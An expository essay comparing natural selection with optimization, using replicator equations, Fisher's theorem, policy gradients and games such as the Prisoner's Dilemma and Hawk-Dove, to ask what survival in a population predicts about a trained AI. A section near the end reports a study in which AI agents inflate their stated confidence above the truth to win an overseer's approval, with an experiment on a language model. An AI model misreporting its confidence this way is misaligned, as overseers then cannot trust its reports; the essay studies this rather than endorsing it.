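# Population Selection and the Single Optimizer: When What Survives Predicts What a Fixed Objective Produces

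## A population under selection and an optimizer with a fixed objective

In selection, some types in a population become more common because they copy themselves faster than others. Optimization is the search for the option that scores highest on some objective. Biologists developed the theory of selection for genes and animal behaviour, and social scientists later applied it to beliefs and norms. Engineers use optimization to train AI systems.

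Both subjects come up in arguments about AI. A developer trains a model to optimize a score the developer picks. Many models then compete for users, money and computing power, and the successful ones get more copies. Writers often use what happens in one of these settings to predict what happens in the other. They reason that if a strategy survives in a competing population, a single optimizer would also arrive at it, or that if an optimizer would choose a strategy, it will survive. Whether either inference is valid depends on details of the population and the optimizer that people usually leave out when they talk about "evolution" and "optimization".

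### How shares change

Suppose a population contains three types, A, B and C, and each individual leaves copies of its own type. The fitness of a type is the rate at which it multiplies: 1.0 for A, 1.2 for B, 1.5 for C. To get a type's share in the next generation, multiply its present share $x_i$ by its fitness $f_i$ and divide by the mean fitness $\bar f$, the average over the population with each type weighted by its share:

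$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

Dividing by the mean keeps the shares adding up to one. If A, B and C start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, mean fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.16, and C's share rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 1.5 / 1.16, or about 0.259.

| Generation | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.16 |
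| 1 | 0.431 | 0.310 | 0.259 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.362 | 0.313 | 0.326 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.295 | 0.306 | 0.399 | 1.26 |

Type B's share of the population grows for two generations and then shrinks, though its fitness stays at 1.2. The spread of C raises the mean fitness, and once the mean passes 1.2, B is below average.

Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, get the continuous version of this rule by letting the steps shrink to zero and dropping the denominator, which only alters the speed of the clock. The result is the replicator equation:

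$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

A type's share grows at a rate equal to its current share times the amount by which its fitness exceeds the mean. At the start of the example, the rates are −0.08 for A, +0.012 for B and +0.068 for C. The rates always sum to zero. After 0.1 units of time, C would hold about 0.2068 of the population. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978. In *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*, Cressman and Tao (2014) call it the first and most important dynamic studied in evolutionary game theory.

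Because $x_i$ multiplies everything on the right-hand side, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, however fit it would have been. The equation also leaves out chance. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that such smooth change requires an infinitely large population, or shares that are averages over many populations.

### Payoffs and stable strategies

In the example each fitness was a constant. Evolutionary game theory deals with the harder case in which an individual's success depends on whom it meets. A payoff matrix lists what a player earns with each strategy against each strategy of a co-player. Here is one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with typical numbers for the player whose strategy stands on the left:

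| | Against Cooperate | Against Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If individuals meet at random, a strategy's fitness is the average payoff in its row, weighted by how common each opposing strategy is, plus the base fitness everyone starts with. In a population where half cooperate, a cooperator earns 1.5 on average and a defector earns 3.

A best response to a strategy is one that does at least as well against it as any other. Defect is the best response to both Cooperate (5 versus 3) and Defect (1 versus 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Strategies can also be mixed, meaning the player chooses at random with set probabilities.

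Nash equilibrium is too weak a test of whether a strategy is stable in a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a game with two strategies, S1 and S2, in which two S1 players earn 2 each when they meet, and in every other pairing both players get 1. Everyone playing S2 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to S1 alone still earns 1. But that player also loses nothing by switching, and once two S1 players meet, they earn more than anyone playing S2, so S1 can spread until it replaces S2.

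The evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought into wide use in 1973, excludes such cases. Let π(a|b) be the payoff of strategy a against strategy b. Then σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ, either π(σ|σ) > π(μ|σ), or the two are equal and π(σ|μ) > π(μ|μ). A mutant must either do worse than incumbents against incumbents, or tie there and do worse than incumbents against mutants. Once an ESS is common, no rare alternative can invade. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but S2 shows that the converse fails. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that a mutant can still win if it arrives in numbers above a threshold they call the invasion barrier.

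In evolutionary game theory, each individual has a built-in strategy, and payoffs change only how many individuals of each kind there are. The individuals don't have to reason, whereas classical game theory assumes a rational player who weighs the options.

### Three meanings of "optimizer"

Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a game with only one player reduces to an optimization problem. With no other players, an option's score depends only on the option itself. A fixed objective is a function of this kind, one that does not change with what other agents do or with how common an option is. It is less clear what it means to optimize one. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski wanted to split the word "optimizer" into two clusters, but conceded that he had examples of the difference and no precise formal statement of it. Three meanings of "optimizer" matter for the inference from populations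 to a single optimizer.

An *ideal maximizer* is an agent that picks the option with the highest score, like the rational player of classical game theory. Suppose the score varies along a line, with a peak of height 3 near the left end, a peak of height 10 near the right end, and a deep valley in between. The ideal maximizer picks the higher peak without having to start somewhere on the line or take time to get there.

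A *local optimizer* improves its score by taking small steps from its current point. The standard example is gradient ascent, which uses the update $x' = x + \alpha \nabla U(x)$, where $U$ is the function to maximize, the gradient $\nabla U$ points in the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the step. If gradient ascent starts at the left end of the line with a small learning rate, it climbs to 3 and stays there. Most training of AI systems is local optimization, including reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training procedure makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

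A *trained system* is what a local optimizer produces, such as a chatbot, as distinct from the training run. It may pursue its own goals, which may differ from the training objective. The online essay *Optimisation* describes training as shaping an AI to take high-reward actions without making it want reward itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about biology in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Taste buds spread because they led our ancestors to food, but they now lead people to eat so much chocolate that they may have fewer children. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an animal's instinctive values as an internal stand-in for fitness, spread across hormones, neurotransmitters and senses whose signals are never combined into one utility function.

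"An optimizer would converge to this strategy" can mean three different things. For an ideal maximizer, it means that the strategy has the highest score. For a local optimizer, it means that a path of improving steps leads to the strategy from the starting point. For a trained system, it is a prediction of how the system will behave, including in situations that never came up in training. Proving one of these claims doesn't settle the other two.

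### One agent's payoff and everyone's average

The objective can be ambiguous too. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an engineer could have an optimizer maximize either a single agent's payoff or the population's average payoff, and the two objectives would give opposite answers. If the share of cooperators, c, is fixed and the agent cannot influence it, the agent earns 1 + c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever c is. But the population's average payoff is 1 + 3c − c², which rises from 1 when nobody cooperates to 3 when everybody does.

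A population under selection is easy to confuse with an optimizer that has a fixed objective because mean fitness appears in the replicator equation. The equation uses mean fitness as the baseline for each type's growth, which does not by itself imply that mean fitness increases.

Yudkowsky's *Anthropomorphic Optimism* recounts that before the mid-1960s some biologists expected predators to restrain their own breeding so as not to exhaust their prey, as a planner in charge of the group's welfare might well order. When Michael Wade later created strong selection between groups of flour beetles in the laboratory, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female ones. One beetle experiment cannot settle how selection between groups works in general, but it does show that even conditions arranged to favour the group can produce an outcome far from anything a well-meaning planner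 would consider.

Yudkowsky thinks the biologists imagined how they would have designed predators and concluded that evolution must have shaped predators that way. He says he encounters the same reasoning about AI.

### The inference in both directions

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage" of AI agents, such as all the deployed copies of a model family, whose members share one policy. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation and must act on one of two objectives without knowing which will be rewarded. A copy that acts on the rewarded objective leaves m copies of itself, and any other copy leaves none. The paper derives the behaviour that makes the lineage grow fastest, and how much slower it grows if it behaves differently. These results are about lineages. Someone who argues that an optimizer would find this behaviour because it survives selection makes a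 further inference, from what makes a lineage grow fastest to what one model will learn from training on a fixed score.

A related shortcut is to replace the population itself with an optimizer. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that AI behaviour adjusts at once to the type that grows fastest, as if an ideal maximizer had picked it. The paper describes this as a time-scale approximation whose accuracy depends on the speed of selection and the number of AI generations per human generation. To illustrate the adjustment, it follows six AI types, equally common at first, through 200 AI generations. Until the adjustment is complete, according to the paper, the alignment that people observe may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

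*An optimizer would choose it, so it will survive.* Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. One would expect such a population to become fitter over time. As Harris puts it, why would an AI make children less intelligent than itself? This expectation about the population is based on what a competent designer would do, and Harris treats it as something that needs proof. He also cites the better-known worry that selection among AI systems could favour traits harmful to people, which starts from the population rather than the designer.

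### Selecting among what exists and planning ahead

The two processes also differ in how they reach an answer. Selection acts on variants that already exist and have had their results, whereas a planner uses a model to predict what each option would lead to and can reject a bad one before anybody tries it. *Optimisation* contrasts bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics with a hacker who looks for a way into a secure system, and gradient descent on Atari games with a program that searches future moves in Connect Four. The essay counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, as a mixture because it trains its policy on games it has played out itself.

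A planner can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but under the replicator equation a type with below-average fitness shrinks regardless of what it might have led to. According to the essay, a planner also keeps pursuing its goal in new circumstances to the extent that its model of the world still holds, while the products of selection generalize rather poorly outside the conditions that shaped them and may not intend the outcomes they reliably reach.

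Gradient descent fits this division awkwardly. One reader of the essay objected that it is hardly selection, because it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no competition. Another replied that both processes work locally and with little or no foresight, and that gradient descent can be pictured as a contest among all the possible small steps. The reply seems right about foresight, and for one class of fitness functions the replicator equation is a form of gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign reversed. But the objection is also partly right, because a single model in training has no neighbours of other types whose numbers could change its strategy's payoff.

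Selection and planning can also produce each other. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that a separate rule of thumb for every kind of interaction may add so much complexity that evolution selects for agents that consistently optimize a utility function, which can include the welfare of others. Conversely, a programmer who runs a genetic algorithm has planned a process of selection. Harris combines the two in a model where AIs propose new types and people decide which of them get the computing power to run. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI that designs its successor might produce something with little in common with itself after a single generation.

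## When payoffs are fixed, selection and gradient ascent agree

The replicator equation becomes a form of gradient ascent when each type's fitness is a constant, unaffected by time or by which other types are around. The whole future of such a population follows from its starting shares. A type's share grows at the relative rate $f_i - \bar f$, so for any two types the mean fitness cancels out:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = f_i - f_j$$

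The ratio of the two shares therefore changes exponentially, at a steady rate set by the difference in fitness. Scaling the shares so that they add up to one gives the full solution:

$$x_i(t) = \frac{x_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}}{\sum_j x_j(0)\,e^{f_j t}}$$

In *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) treat types as candidate solutions to an optimization problem and fitness as the objective. They note that the fittest type's share goes to one in the long run.

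Suppose A, B and C have fitness 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and start with shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Time | A | B | C | Mean fitness | Rate of increase of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1.011 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 1.032 | 0.0034 |
| 20 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 1.083 | 0.0066 |
| 22.5 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 | 1.100 | 0.0068 |
| 30 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.146 | 0.0052 |
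| 40 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.181 | 0.0020 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 1.198 | 0.0002 |

Type A starts out 90 times as common as C, and C gains on it at a rate of 0.2, so C draws level at t = ln(90)/0.2, or about 22.5. Type B peaks at that same moment, because the mean fitness is then passing 1.1, and so B never leads. (With separate generations, $e^{f_i t}$ becomes $f_i^n$ after n generations. C then passes A in the 25th generation, when B is briefly the most common type, and takes the lead in the 26th.)

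### Fisher's theorem

The last column of the table is also the variance in fitness. To see why, differentiate the mean fitness while holding every $f_i$ constant:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,x_i\,(f_i - \bar f) = \sum_i x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The second step works because the terms $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$ add up to zero, so subtracting $\bar f$ from the first factor doesn't change the sum. The result is a simple form of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit.

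The theorem is a special case of the Price equation, which tracks the average of any trait z. Harris derives it for separate generations:

$$\bar z' - \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_i \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}\,(z_i' - z_i)$$

Here $z_i'$ is the average trait value among the offspring of type i. The first term is the effect of selection, which raises the average if fitter types have more of the trait. The second is the effect of offspring differing from their parents. If the trait is fitness itself and every type copies itself exactly, the second term is zero and the first becomes $\mathrm{Var}(f)/\bar f$. In the earlier example with fitness 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the initial variance was 0.0364 and the initial mean was 1.16, so the mean should rise by 0.031, to 1.19, as it did.

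Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, stresses that the Price equation is only a way of writing down change. It holds for any population, including one whose mean fitness is collapsing. Fisher's result is a substantive claim because it assumes the second term is zero. Harmful mutations make that term negative, and it can also be negative when fitness depends on the shares, because offspring then live among different neighbours than their parents did.

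### Selection as steepest ascent

A process can raise mean fitness without being gradient ascent, because many directions lead uphill and gradient ascent takes the steepest. Which direction is steepest depends on how one measures the length of a step. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) illustrates this with a trip from Rome to Chicago. The two cities have nearly the same latitude, so the shortest route on a flat grid of latitude and longitude runs almost due west, but the shortest route over the globe starts out north-west.

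Suppose one measured the distance between two populations in the ordinary way, by adding up the squared changes in the shares. The gradient of mean fitness with respect to $x_i$ is just $f_i$, and keeping the shares' total at one requires subtracting the plain average of the fitnesses:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j f_j$$

In the example, A's share would fall by 0.1 per unit of time, B's would stay constant and C's would rise by 0.1, whatever their current shares. C would overtake A at t = 4.45 instead of 22.5. A fit type with a share of zero would also start growing, which cannot happen through copying.

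The Fisher-Rao metric, which biologists also call the Shahshahani metric, divides the squared change in each type's share by its current share, so the squared length of a small step is $\sum_i (dx_i)^2 / x_i$. A change from 1% to 2% adds fifty times as much to the squared length as a change from 50% to 51%. This is a reasonable way to compare distributions because the first change is much easier to detect in a random sample.

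The direction v that raises mean fitness most for a given length maximizes $\sum_i f_i v_i$ with $\sum_i v_i^2/x_i$ held fixed and $\sum_i v_i = 0$. Lagrange multipliers give $v_i$ proportional to $x_i(f_i - \lambda)$ for some constant λ, and these components sum to zero only if λ is the mean fitness $\bar f$. The steepest direction is therefore $x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Machine-learning researchers call this natural gradient ascent.

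The Fisher-Rao metric is justified independently of this result, because the direction it gives doesn't depend on how one parameterizes the distribution. Describing the same distribution by the logarithms of the shares, for example, gives the same path. The path of ordinary gradient ascent does depend on the parameterization, and most AI training uses ordinary gradient ascent or variants of it. The identity therefore shows that selection on constant fitness is an optimizer with mean fitness as its fixed objective, but not whether it behaves like the optimizer someone actually runs.

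Two other procedures follow the same exponential solution. In the multiplicative weights method, a forecaster keeps a weight on each of several experts, multiplies it after each round by a factor that grows with the expert's success, and rescales. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the data under it and rescales; Frank shows that the rescaled likelihood takes the place of relative fitness. If A, B and C were hypotheses with prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and each observation favoured C over A by 0.2 in log-likelihood, C would become more probable than A at the 23rd observation. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, just like a type with a share of zero.

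### The ordinary policy gradient takes a different path

In reinforcement learning, a common way to represent a policy is to give each action i a score $\theta_i$ and choose it with probability $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, a formula known as the softmax. Let $f_i$ be the fixed average reward for action i, and $J = \sum_i \pi_i f_i$ the policy's average reward. The ordinary policy gradient moves each score along the slope of J:

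$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(f_i - J)$$

The first of these two equations gives the resulting change in the probabilities, and the second is the replicator equation in the same notation.

$$\text{Policy gradient:}\quad \frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\Big[\pi_i(f_i - J) - \sum_j \pi_j^2\,(f_j - J)\Big]$$

$$\text{Replicator:}\quad \frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(f_i - J)$$

The policy gradient has an extra factor of $\pi_i$, because a learner that rarely tries an action rarely updates that action's score. If there is a single best action and it starts with a positive probability, its probability approaches 1 under both equations, though along different paths.

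The same three options are now actions, chosen with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At the start, C's probability rises by 0.0019 per unit of time under the replicator equation and by 0.0001 under the policy gradient. Under the policy gradient, B's relative growth is faster than C's (1.6% against 1.0% per unit of time), though C has the higher payoff. In a numerical solution of the policy gradient equation, B overtakes A at about t = 70, when C's probability is still about 2%, and C takes the lead only at around t = 880. A higher learning rate would shorten these times but would not remove the long period in which B leads. An engineer who stopped training at t = 300 would have a policy that picks B about 95% of the time, and could easily mistake B for the optimum.

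Ties also come out differently. If B and C both paid 1.2, selection would remove A and leave B and C at their original ratio of nine to one for good. Under the policy gradient,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_C} = (\pi_B - \pi_C)(1.2 - J)$$

which is positive for as long as any A is left. B keeps gaining on C, ever more slowly but without limit. Both processes approach the same average reward, so the objective alone doesn't settle which mixture of equally good options one ends up with.

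These equations also treat each option's probability as separately adjustable, which isn't possible in a large neural network because it has far more possible outputs than parameters. Raab and colleagues prove that natural gradient descent on the parameters still gives the best available approximation to the replicator equation, measured by mean squared error in the options' relative growth rates. How good that approximation is depends on which distributions the network can represent, and the theorem doesn't cover ordinary gradient descent.

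### Small mutations and noisy gradient steps

So far no new types have appeared. Mutation supplies them. If mutations are small, repeated mutation and selection also follow the gradient on average, without anyone calculating it.

Let a genome be a list of numbers w, like the weights of a neural network, with a fixed fitness f(w). A parent leaves an exact copy and a mutant w + ε, where the mutation ε is equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two becomes the next parent. The probability P that it is the mutant depends only on the mutant's fitness advantage over the copy, and never falls as that advantage grows.

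For a small mutation, the advantage is approximately $\varepsilon \cdot \nabla f$, the slope in the direction of the mutation times its size. The expected step is the average of each mutation weighted by its chance of winning:

$$E[\Delta w] = E\big[\varepsilon\, P(\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f)\big] \approx P'(0)\,\sigma^2\,\nabla f$$

We get the right-hand side by writing P as P(0) plus P′(0) times the advantage. The constant term contributes nothing because mutations in opposite directions cancel. In the other term, the components perpendicular to the gradient also cancel, leaving a vector along the gradient. Here σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The model only has to assume that fitter variants win more often for the gradient to appear.

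The proof needs these assumptions:

- a fixed fitness function
- a genome of continuous numbers whose length doesn't change
- mutations with no preferred direction
- mutations so small that the landscape looks flat over a single step
- a population of one parent and its two offspring
- no exchange of genes between lineages

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. If mutations have preferred directions, the process still climbs on average, but along a skewed gradient. The population can be larger if each mutation takes over or dies out before the next one arises. Exchange of genes even helps, because several tiny mutations can spread at once in a well-mixed population without interfering with each other. The first assumption, that fitness doesn't depend on the rest of the population, matters most here. Without it, the closest parallel in machine learning is self-play, where a system trains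 against copies of itself.

A serious objection to calling this process stochastic gradient descent is that the noise has a different source. In machine learning, stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of training examples, so its noise comes from the choice of examples. If two parameters have an average gradient of zero, but each example pushes both up or both down, stochastic gradient descent moves them together. The mutation model moves them independently, because its mutations have no preferred direction and neither parameter affects the chance of winning. In plain gradient descent, the engineer also sets the learning rate, whereas the step size in the mutation model depends on the shape of P and the size of the mutations. With larger steps, the result of trying a mutant also depends on the curvature of the landscape, which a gradient step does not take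 into account.

A defender of the comparison can reply that engineers routinely use optimizers that rescale their steps and still regard them as relatives of gradient descent. Varying the environment at random between generations would also act like the random batch, and could make the two parameters move together. This reply preserves a similarity between selection and gradient descent but concedes that they are not strictly equivalent. I think the difference matters more for how the process gets there than for where it is heading.

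The noise in such a process is large relative to the expected step. Suppose the slope is 2 in some direction, mutations have a standard deviation of 0.01, and P is the logistic curve, for which P′(0) is 1/4. The expected step is then 0.25 × 0.0001 × 2 = 0.00005 per generation, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.007. Over many generations, the expected total climb grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the standard deviation of the accumulated noise grows with the square root of that number, so the two become equal after about 20,000 generations.

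### Which optimizers count as evolution

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer 2026) reviews two earlier results connecting evolution to gradient descent. In 2021 Whitelam and colleagues showed that randomly mutating a neural network's weights, and accepting or rejecting each mutation by a standard rule from statistical physics, approximates gradient descent with Gaussian noise. In 2023 Kucharavy and colleagues started from an established model in population genetics and recovered stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case. Grimmer objects that the first result relies on a "temperature" that has no place in population genetics, and that the second covers only optimizers that treat all directions alike.

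Frank covers many more algorithms with a single formula for how the parameters θ change in one step:

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

The force f is the slope of performance, the metric M stretches or shrinks the step in each direction, the bias b includes effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For a population under selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. If a population varies a lot in height but hardly at all in weight, equally strong selection on both will change height much more than weight. In Newton's method, M comes from the curvature of the objective. Adam, a widely used optimizer for neural networks, estimates M from past gradients and adds momentum through b.

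Frank gets the formula by rearranging the Price equation, so it can describe almost any algorithm. Grimmer objects that the formula sorts optimizers without showing which ones an evolving population could carry out, and that the noise term is simply added at the end.

Grimmer's own derivation begins with a large asexual population, a fitness function that doesn't depend on the shares of the types, and random mutations of variance μ² in every direction. He divides the population into small bell-shaped groups and follows one of them. If a group's genomes have mean φ and covariance V, and V is small compared with the scale on which log fitness curves, then to a good approximation the next generation has

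$$\phi' = \phi + V\,\nabla \log F(\phi), \qquad V' = V + \mu^2 I$$

where F is the fitness function and I the identity matrix. The group climbs the gradient, and its own variation serves as the learning rate. But mutation keeps widening the group until the approximation fails. Grimmer's remedy is to pick a smaller group within it at random and follow that one. The smaller group's mean differs from the larger group's by a random amount ξ, with covariance W, and the bookkeeping works out only if

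$$W = \mu^2 I - (V' - V)$$

A constant learning rate thus requires noise of variance μ² in every generation. Engineers often shrink the learning rate during training, for example as c/t, which requires additional noise of c/(t² + t). Adding the right noise makes many established optimizers fit the scheme, though Adam also needs a change to its momentum term.

This partly answers the objection about noise. Grimmer lets the fitness function vary at random between generations, which makes the gradient fluctuate as it does with random batches of examples, and he derives the remaining noise from the mutation rate. But an ordinary training run doesn't contain the required amount of that remaining noise, so his theorem doesn't show that ordinary training simulates evolution. In the theorem, one run also corresponds to only one line of descent. Recovering the population requires combining many runs,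 with more weight on those whose ancestors multiplied faster.

### The best option among those present

Selection on constant fitness doesn't get stuck on local peaks if the best type is already in the population. Mean fitness is a weighted average of the types' fitnesses, so shifting share from a worse type to a better one always raises it, however different the two types are. On the earlier line with peaks of height 3 and 10, the replicator equation moves everyone to the higher peak if even a tiny share of the population starts there, whereas gradient ascent from the left end gets stuck on the lower one.

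If everyone starts near the left end and mutations are small, the population will also climb to 3 and may stay there for a very long time. Selection and the local optimizer then agree, and both differ from the ideal maximizer. The peak a process will reach is therefore easier to predict from its starting options and how far it can step than from whether it is selection or gradient ascent.

A population can explore more of a fitness landscape than a single run. Grimmer describes a maze in which fitness is constant in the corridors, zero at the walls, and higher beyond the exit. The gradient in the corridors is zero, so an optimizer without noise never moves. A large population spreads along all the corridors by mutation, and some of its members eventually get out. A single line of descent can also get out, but it has to wander to the exit by chance.

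Covering every option is realistic only when there are few. Raab and colleagues point out that tracking each option separately takes memory that grows with the number of options, which rules out this approach for something like the weights of a neural network. Selection also reduces the variety it works on. Otwinowski and LaMont find that weak selection barely favours the better candidates, while strong selection leaves so few that they reveal little about the landscape. Their algorithm keeps generating new candidates by recombining old ones, and adjusts the strength of selection to hold diversity constant. When they set the diversity target too low, the algorithm converged away from the optimum.

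### An example: reporting confidence to an overseer

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, apply both processes to the same fixed objective. An AI agent states its confidence r that a proposed action will succeed, and an overseer approves the action if r reaches a threshold. The agent loses points for inaccurate confidence and gains points for acting with approval. If the true chance of success is p, its expected payoff, leaving out a constant, is

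$$V(r) = -w_C\,(r - p)^2 + w_A R\,q(r)$$

where q(r) is 1 if the overseer approves and 0 otherwise, R is the reward for the task, and the weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set how much accuracy and autonomy count. One theorem in the paper states that a rational agent, a policy gradient and an evolving population will all move away from the honest report r = p, under certain conditions.

Let p be 0.5, the threshold 0.7, $w_C$ = 1 and $w_A R$ = 0.1. An honest report of 0.5 earns 0, and a report of 0.7 earns −0.04 + 0.1 = 0.06, which is the highest possible payoff. A rational agent, meaning an ideal maximizer, therefore reports 0.7. A population under selection also ends up reporting 0.7 if it starts with reports of every size. If every initial report is below 0.7, selection favours the honest one, an exception stated in the proof.

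The claim about policy gradients is weaker. For a policy whose reports scatter symmetrically around a mean, such as a normal distribution, the theorem shows that the gradient at the honest report points upwards, but not how far the policy will go. With the numbers above and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean report rises to about 0.70. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the policy almost never produces a report high enough for approval, and the mean settles less than a billionth above 0.5. A method that climbs V from the honest report without scatter stays where it is, because a slightly higher report is less accurate and still isn't approved. Lovén and colleagues state this last limit. Their label for the theorem, "optimizer-independence", is therefore too strong for a sharp threshold, because the three processes share a highest peak but a local optimizer may not reach it.

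Their experiment tests selection among existing candidates. They sampled up to 32 answers per question from Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weights language model, computed a confidence for each answer from the probabilities the model gave its words, and kept the answer with the highest payoff. On questions where the model's real accuracy was below the threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% of single answers taken without selection. With 32 candidates, selecting with a large bonus for approval produced a squared error in confidence 41% higher than selecting for accuracy alone. They did not change the model's weights, so the experiment supports the prediction about selection but does not show whether training on the same payoff would teach a model to inflate its confidence.

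## When payoffs depend on who else is present

When fitness is fixed, selection raises the mean because fitter types gain share and nothing else changes. In a game, the fitnesses change too. If individuals meet at random and $a_{ij}$ is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, type i has fitness

$$f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j = (Ax)_i$$

where A is the payoff matrix and x the list of shares. Under the replicator equation, the change in mean fitness then has two parts:

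$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \mathrm{Var}(f) + \sum_i x_i\,\frac{df_i}{dt}$$

The change in mean fitness under selection is the sum of two parts. The first is the variance in fitness from Fisher's theorem, which is never negative. The second is the average change in each type's fitness as its neighbours change, which can be positive or negative. If the second part is negative and greater in magnitude than the variance, selection lowers mean fitness.

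### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a share c of cooperators, a defector always earns 1 + c more than a cooperator. The replicator equation becomes dc/dt = −c(1 − c)(1 + c). A population that starts with 90% cooperators develops like this:

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
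| 0 | 0.900 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 0.605 | 1.81 | 3.42 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.81 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.04 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

The mean payoff falls from 2.89 towards 1 without any mutation or bad luck, even though the fitter type is gaining share at every moment. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) plots the same flow and finds that it leads the whole population to mutual defection.

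At the start, the variance in fitness is 0.325, so mean fitness would rise at that rate if payoffs were fixed. But both types earn less as cooperators disappear, which contributes −0.530 to the rate, so mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.205.

At c = 0.9, a defector who switches to cooperation loses 1.9, while everyone else together gains 3.1, so the total payoff rises by 1.2. Selection depends only on the loss of 1.9, because only the individual's own payoff affects how many copies it leaves.

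An ideal maximizer of its own payoff would also defect, since it too would ignore the 3.1. So in this game selection leads to the same choice as a selfish maximizer would make, not the one a planner maximizing the average payoff would make.

### Hawk-Dove

Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game to study animal contests, and Hofbauer and Sigmund note that economists call the same game Chicken. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove backs down. When two Hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 4, so each earns (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. Two Doves share the prize.

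| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If p is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 2 − 3p and a Dove earns 1 − p. Hawks earn more than Doves when p is below one half and less when it is above, so any mixed population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, where both types earn 0.5.

The mean payoff is 1 − 2p². A planner maximizing it would choose a population with no Hawks, where everyone earns 1. Selection can raise or lower the mean payoff, which rises from −0.62 to 0.5 when the population starts at 90% Hawks and falls from 0.98 to 0.5 when it starts at 10%. At the resting point, the slope of the mean payoff is −2, so having fewer Hawks would still raise it.

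Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish maximizer doesn't reproduce the population's outcome here either. Against a fixed mix with a share q of Hawks, an agent that plays Hawk with probability h earns 1 − q + h(1 − 2q). This is linear in h, so the agent should always play Hawk if q is below one half and always play Dove if q is above. At exactly one half, every h earns the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the even mix. That mix is nevertheless an ESS, because a mutant that plays Hawk with any other probability earns the same as incumbents do against incumbents, but less than they do against mutants. The population stays at one half because payoffs change when the mix does, and an agent facing a fixed mix never encounters that change.

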